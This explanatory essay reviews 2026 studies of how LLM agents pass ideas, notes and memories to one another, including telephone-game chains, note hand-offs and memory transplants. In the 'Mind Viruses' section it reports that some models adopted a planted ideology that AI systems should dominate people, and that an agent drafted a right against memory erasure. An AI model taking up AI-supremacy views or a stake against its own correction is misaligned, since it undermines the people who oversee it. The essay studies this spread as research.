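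Perez and colleagues had language models play a written version of the game of telephone. They used six models that are no longer current: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, two versions of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each chain had 50 agents running on the same model. The first agent received a text written by a person, and each later agent saw only the previous agent's version.

The instructions were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it for a new text, or continue it. Each combination of model and instruction was run five times on each of 20 starting texts, for a total of 1,800 chains. Software scored each version's length, positivity, toxicity (rude or disrespectful language) and difficulty (roughly the years of schooling a reader would need).

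Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero in most chains. Positivity was much more durable, and agents that only rephrased the texts largely preserved the original range from negative to positive. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smaller Llama model, but longer with GPT-4o mini and Mixtral.

A model's first rewrite was often a poor predictor of how a chain of rewrites would end. In one comparison, Mistral 7B's first versions were less toxic than those of the smaller Llama model, but after nine rewrites Llama's were much less toxic.

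Perez and colleagues estimated the attractors by fitting a straight line to the scores:

score after 50 rewrites = *I* + *s* × starting score.

The slope, *s*, is the share of the difference between two starting texts' scores that remains after 50 agents have changed the texts. If more groups of 50 agents changed a text in the same way, its score would approach *I* ÷ (1 − *s*), the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − *s*.

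If *I* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.2, the attractor is at 0.5. A text that starts at 0 scores 0.4 after 50 rewrites and 0.48 after 100, while a text that starts at 1 scores 0.6 and then 0.52. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.2 to 0.04. If the gap shrank by the same proportion at every rewrite, each one would remove only about 3% of it. A single rewrite would therefore look almost perfect, even though 50 of them would remove four fifths of the original difference.

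The stronger the attractor, therefore, the less the starting text affects the result. At a strength of 1, it has no effect on the average result, while at 0 the original differences survive in full. Attractors were stronger for toxicity than for the other properties, and stronger when agents had freer instructions. They were weakest when agents rephrased the text and strongest when agents continued it, although continuing a text moves away from its opening by design.

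Every combination of property, model and instruction had an attractor by this definition, but that was hard to avoid, because the researchers chose starting texts that covered the whole range of scores, and a text at the top of a limited scale can only move down. Fitting a straight line can also put an attractor in the wrong place. If half the chains ended at −0.9 and half at 0.9 regardless of where they started, the line would be flat and put the attractor at 0, where no chain had ended. With both Llama models, the positivity scores did end up in two separate clusters.

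None of the four properties is a belief, and a polite text can recommend exploitation. The experiment is more useful for its method, which works for any view researchers can score. They could start some chains with trusting advice and others with suspicious advice, then measure how much of the difference remains later in the chains.

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) also found heavy losses followed by stability, using a newer model. The study passed a 195-word news article about a library renovation along chains of 100 Gemini 3.0 Flash agents. Of the article's 26 trackable facts and qualifications, an average of 8.8 survived, and agents lost most of the others in the first 20 steps. Names and places lasted longest, while evidence and expressions of doubt disappeared quickly.

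In other chains, texts that differed in certainty, emotion and balance moved toward moderate confidence, muted emotion and an analytical structure. The researchers told each agent to share the important parts of what it received, so some of the loss came from the instructions. Agents told to repeat everything would presumably lose less. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) also cites several studies of repeated paraphrase and translation that found similar cumulative changes.

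The loss of qualifications could matter for cooperation, because repeated retelling might reduce "help those who help others" to "help others", which defectors can exploit. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked doubts and hedges in a news story, not conditions in a rule, so this is a guess. It would be easy to test by counting how many agents the rule passes through before it loses the condition.

### What inherited notes lose

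Each agent in a telephone game sees only the latest version of the text. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such setups as Markov chains because the next version depends only on the current one and the instruction. An agent that could read the older versions, or the evidence behind them, might do better.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text-based games whose rules the players had to discover. Either a single agent played eight times and kept its whole history, or eight agents played once each and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. The starting position changed every time, so only knowledge of the rules was worth passing on. A note was long enough to hold the rules of any of the games, and a good summary raised the weakest model's success rate from 0.6% to 95.8% of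 attempts.

All six models learned less in the chain than from their own history. Between 19% and 48% of the gain was lost when agents passed on notes, and the eighth agent did about as well as a single agent on its fourth attempt.

Replacing the agent did not cause this loss. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier games, it did as well as one that had played them all. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. Liu also let the writers consult the complete record, but still limited the notes to 300 characters. This recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest, with the clearest gains in the stronger models. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes then contained 47% of a game's rules, up from 24%. Instructions to record evidence or revise the inherited note made little difference.

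A worldview may be especially vulnerable to this kind of loss, because it takes many encounters to learn how others behave. An agent might see one partner betray another and write "trust no one", although the record of earlier rounds would show that betrayal was rare. Similarly, the newcomers in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game did not inherit the records of the survivors' games.

### Ideas that ask to be passed on

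*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that come with an urge to spread them. In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared programming project, and one had instructions to promote an ideology. After 30 turns, a judging model read the other agents' memory files and scored how strongly each file advocated the ideology, from 0 to 3. Only a score of 3 counted as adoption.

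Whether an idea spread depended on which agents received it. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents sometimes adopted the view that AI systems should dominate people, while GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did not. Harmless ideas, such as concern for whales, spread more widely. Agents without a task were more receptive, and agents with a short warning in their instructions almost never adopted the ideas.

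Few agents adopted the ideology when its promoter could reach the others only through one colleague. The strict threshold does not count milder versions of the ideology, so some of the agents counted as non-adopters may have adopted one.

The messages that Papadopoulos and colleagues print contain signs of reconstruction. The agent promoting whale conservation asked the others what insight they had brought to the surface on their last "breach", as if they were whales. An agent programming a simple cipher replied that preservation mattered in its code, because each character should stay the same unless the cipher shifted it. It kept the image and the theme but applied them to its own job. The original subject also survived, since the group later started a project on whale sounds and recorded it in memory.

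In another example, the promoter's instructions were an emotional plea about an AI losing its memories. A GPT-5.4 agent's final notes contained a dry outline of arguments about moral status and a proposed right against arbitrary memory erasure. This resembles the muting of emotion that Ghafouri and Ferrara measured, although one example isn't enough to show how common it is.

### When memories change owners

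Experimenters can give one agent's memories to another, which is impossible with people. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) did this in a simulated social world in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. Fifty agents, each with a fixed persona and a memory it wrote itself, could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats. They had no assigned goals. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting conditions.

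In every run, agents first contacted many others and then settled into a few lasting relationships. About 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs stayed in contact for at least seven hours in a row. Twenty-three pairs formed lasting relationships in four or more of the ten worlds, compared with the 12 expected if each agent had kept the same number of lasting partners but the partners had been random.

The worlds had no contact with one another, so the recurring pairs cannot have inherited their relationships from an earlier world. Having the same personas and the same model led the agents to form some of the same relationships in separate worlds. The pattern may not be general. It did not appear in ten worlds that ran on Llama 4 Scout, and tests with other sets of personas used five worlds each, too few to detect an effect of the same size.

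In the memory experiment, Alisch and colleagues added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to a separate world. They then swapped memories between this agent and 20 ordinary ones, and gave every version a large set of personality tests. The table shows the average distance from the centre of the ordinary population, on a scale where 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme result.

| | Ordinary memory | Authoritarian memory |
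|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary persona** | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| **Authoritarian persona** | 0.57 | 0.90 |

Changing either the memory or the persona alone moved an ordinary agent more than halfway toward the authoritarian one. Memory had a slightly larger effect, but an agent with authoritarian memories and an ordinary persona was still much less extreme than the original authoritarian agent.

The researchers also swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents, Jacquelynn and Leonard, and restarted the world. The swap changed how the two agents behaved toward others. Over the next 24 hours, Jacquelynn sent 1,148 messages, 37% of them to Leonard's former partners and 10% to her own. In an unchanged copy of the world, she sent 53. Leonard's closest partner, Mary, stopped writing to the agent with Leonard's persona and began writing to the one with his memories.

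Still, giving an agent another persona changed how active it was about as much as giving it another memory and history, and agents given new memories kept much of their old wording. In another live exchange, an ordinary agent received the memory and history of the authoritarian agent, which had fallen silent, and then did nothing for 24 hours. This result is harder to interpret, because a long record of inactivity might make any agent inactive, whatever worldview the record contained.

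The transplants are good evidence that stored text can carry a disposition from one agent to another, but weaker evidence of cultural transmission, because the experimenters transferred the memories and copied them exactly. In an ordinary conversation, Leonard would have told Jacquelynn only a little of what he remembered, and she would have written it down in her own way. All the personality results also come from a single authoritarian donor, and another donor's memories might have less influence.

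### Texts that outlive their writers

Agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) could create named texts, called artefacts, which stayed in place after their creators died. Any agent that came across an artefact could read, change, move or destroy it. Each run started with twenty agents on a grid, where they had to collect food and could reproduce, share energy or steal it. No agent could live for more than 100 time steps, while a run could last 3,000.

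One lineage of artefacts began with records of first meetings and offers to collaborate. Later agents turned these into a formal procedure for sharing energy and then a master plan, which also drew on other agents' maps of food. Another series recorded a political dispute. At step 2,603, an agent wrote an artefact ordering everyone to report to a command post. Manifestos for independence appeared from step 2,664, and at step 2,790 an agent issued a new mandate, threatening to destroy unauthorised collaborations. Agents' lifespans are limited, so the author of the last text cannot have been alive when the first one appeared.

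In runs where agents could create artefacts but not see them, lineages stayed short, and groups showed the least collective memory and division of labour. Individual agents were also less altruistic and more aggressive. Norms were still common, probably because agents passed them on in conversation, but *TerraLingua* suggests that these norms were less durable.

*TerraLingua* describes its lineages as consistent with cumulative culture, in which later generations improve on what earlier ones left them. This requires agents to transmit artefacts faithfully, keep useful changes and continue to refine them. Artefacts were somewhat more complex when agents could read them, with an average score of 0.68 compared with 0.60 when they could not. However, complexity is a poor measure of usefulness, and populations that could read artefacts survived for fewer steps on average (1,671 compared with 2,251).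 Reading may have distracted agents from finding food.

The lineages are also uncertain. Claude Haiku 4.5 inferred them by checking whether each document reused or directly referenced texts its author had seen, but two agents on the same model could write similar documents without either borrowing from the other. The longest lineage in a standard run averaged 175 links over 1,671 steps, or about one every ten steps. Many links must therefore join texts written within a single lifetime, and some may be one agent's revisions of its own work.

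### When agreement is evidence of culture

Agreement among agents is weak evidence of transmission, because a shared starting bias or changes in membership can also produce it. The content of the shared view can help researchers judge how much of its spread is due to inheritance.

Unusual details are better for tracing a lineage than the broad principles that make up most of a worldview, because agents are less likely to arrive at them independently. Suppose newcomers who read a note adopt its advice 90% of the time. If the note advises fairness, perhaps 60% of newcomers would have recommended the same thing without reading it, so reading the note makes that recommendation only 1.5 times as likely. If the note advises a first donation of exactly 62%, as one of the donor-game strategies did, perhaps 1% of newcomers would choose that number independently, so reading the note makes it 90 times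 as likely.

Experiments that change the inherited text provide even stronger evidence, because they do not depend on guessing what agents would have written. Alisch and colleagues' transplants changed later behaviour, and hiding *TerraLingua*'s artefacts changed how groups organised themselves. But the transplants bypassed the agents' own retelling, and *TerraLingua* did not test whether populations given opposing texts would stay different.

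A fuller test would use the two groups described earlier, one with trusting founders and one with suspicious founders, both on the same model. After replacing every founder, researchers would swap the groups' notes and keep replacing members. If the groups had real traditions, each would gradually adopt the other's behaviour. If both had reached the same view before the swap, the notes would have made no lasting difference. A third group with no inherited notes would indicate what the model does by default.

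### How agents differ from people

People cannot copy their memories to one another, so they learn from what others say and do. Agents can learn in the same slow way, but software can also copy an agent's whole memory exactly. People's minds change as they learn from their culture, whereas an agent can instantly lose everything it has learned from others if a file is deleted. An agent's traditions could therefore last unusually long or be lost unusually easily, depending on how its owner manages storage.

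Agents are not necessarily better than people at passing on what they have learned. Liu's experiment follows one by Tessler and colleagues (2021), in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games and left messages for the next player. These chains improved almost as fast as individuals with unlimited attempts, whereas the language models in Liu's experiment fell well behind. The results are not directly comparable, because each person had two attempts while each model had one, and the games were different.

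Turnover also differs between people and agents. A child takes years to learn how people treat one another, whereas a new agent has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, including stories, laws and advice about cooperation. It can often reconstruct a missing principle from this knowledge, which makes traditions look more faithfully passed on than they are. The newcomer also usually runs on the same model as the agent it replaces, so the change is smaller than when one person succeeds another. This may be why replacing agents did no harm in Liu's experiment as long as the full record was available.

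People differ in their bodies, upbringings and experiences, so an idea that spreads among them has to survive being changed in different ways. In a population that runs on one model, every agent is likely to change it in much the same direction. Developers can also move the attractor, the point that texts drift toward as they are retold, for all the agents at once. Perez and colleagues compared models before and after they were trained to follow instructions, and found that the attractor for length had moved toward shorter texts and the one for difficulty toward harder texts. In mixed populations, agents on one model may refuse an idea that agents on another would spread, as they did in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiment, so it is harder for a view to become common there.
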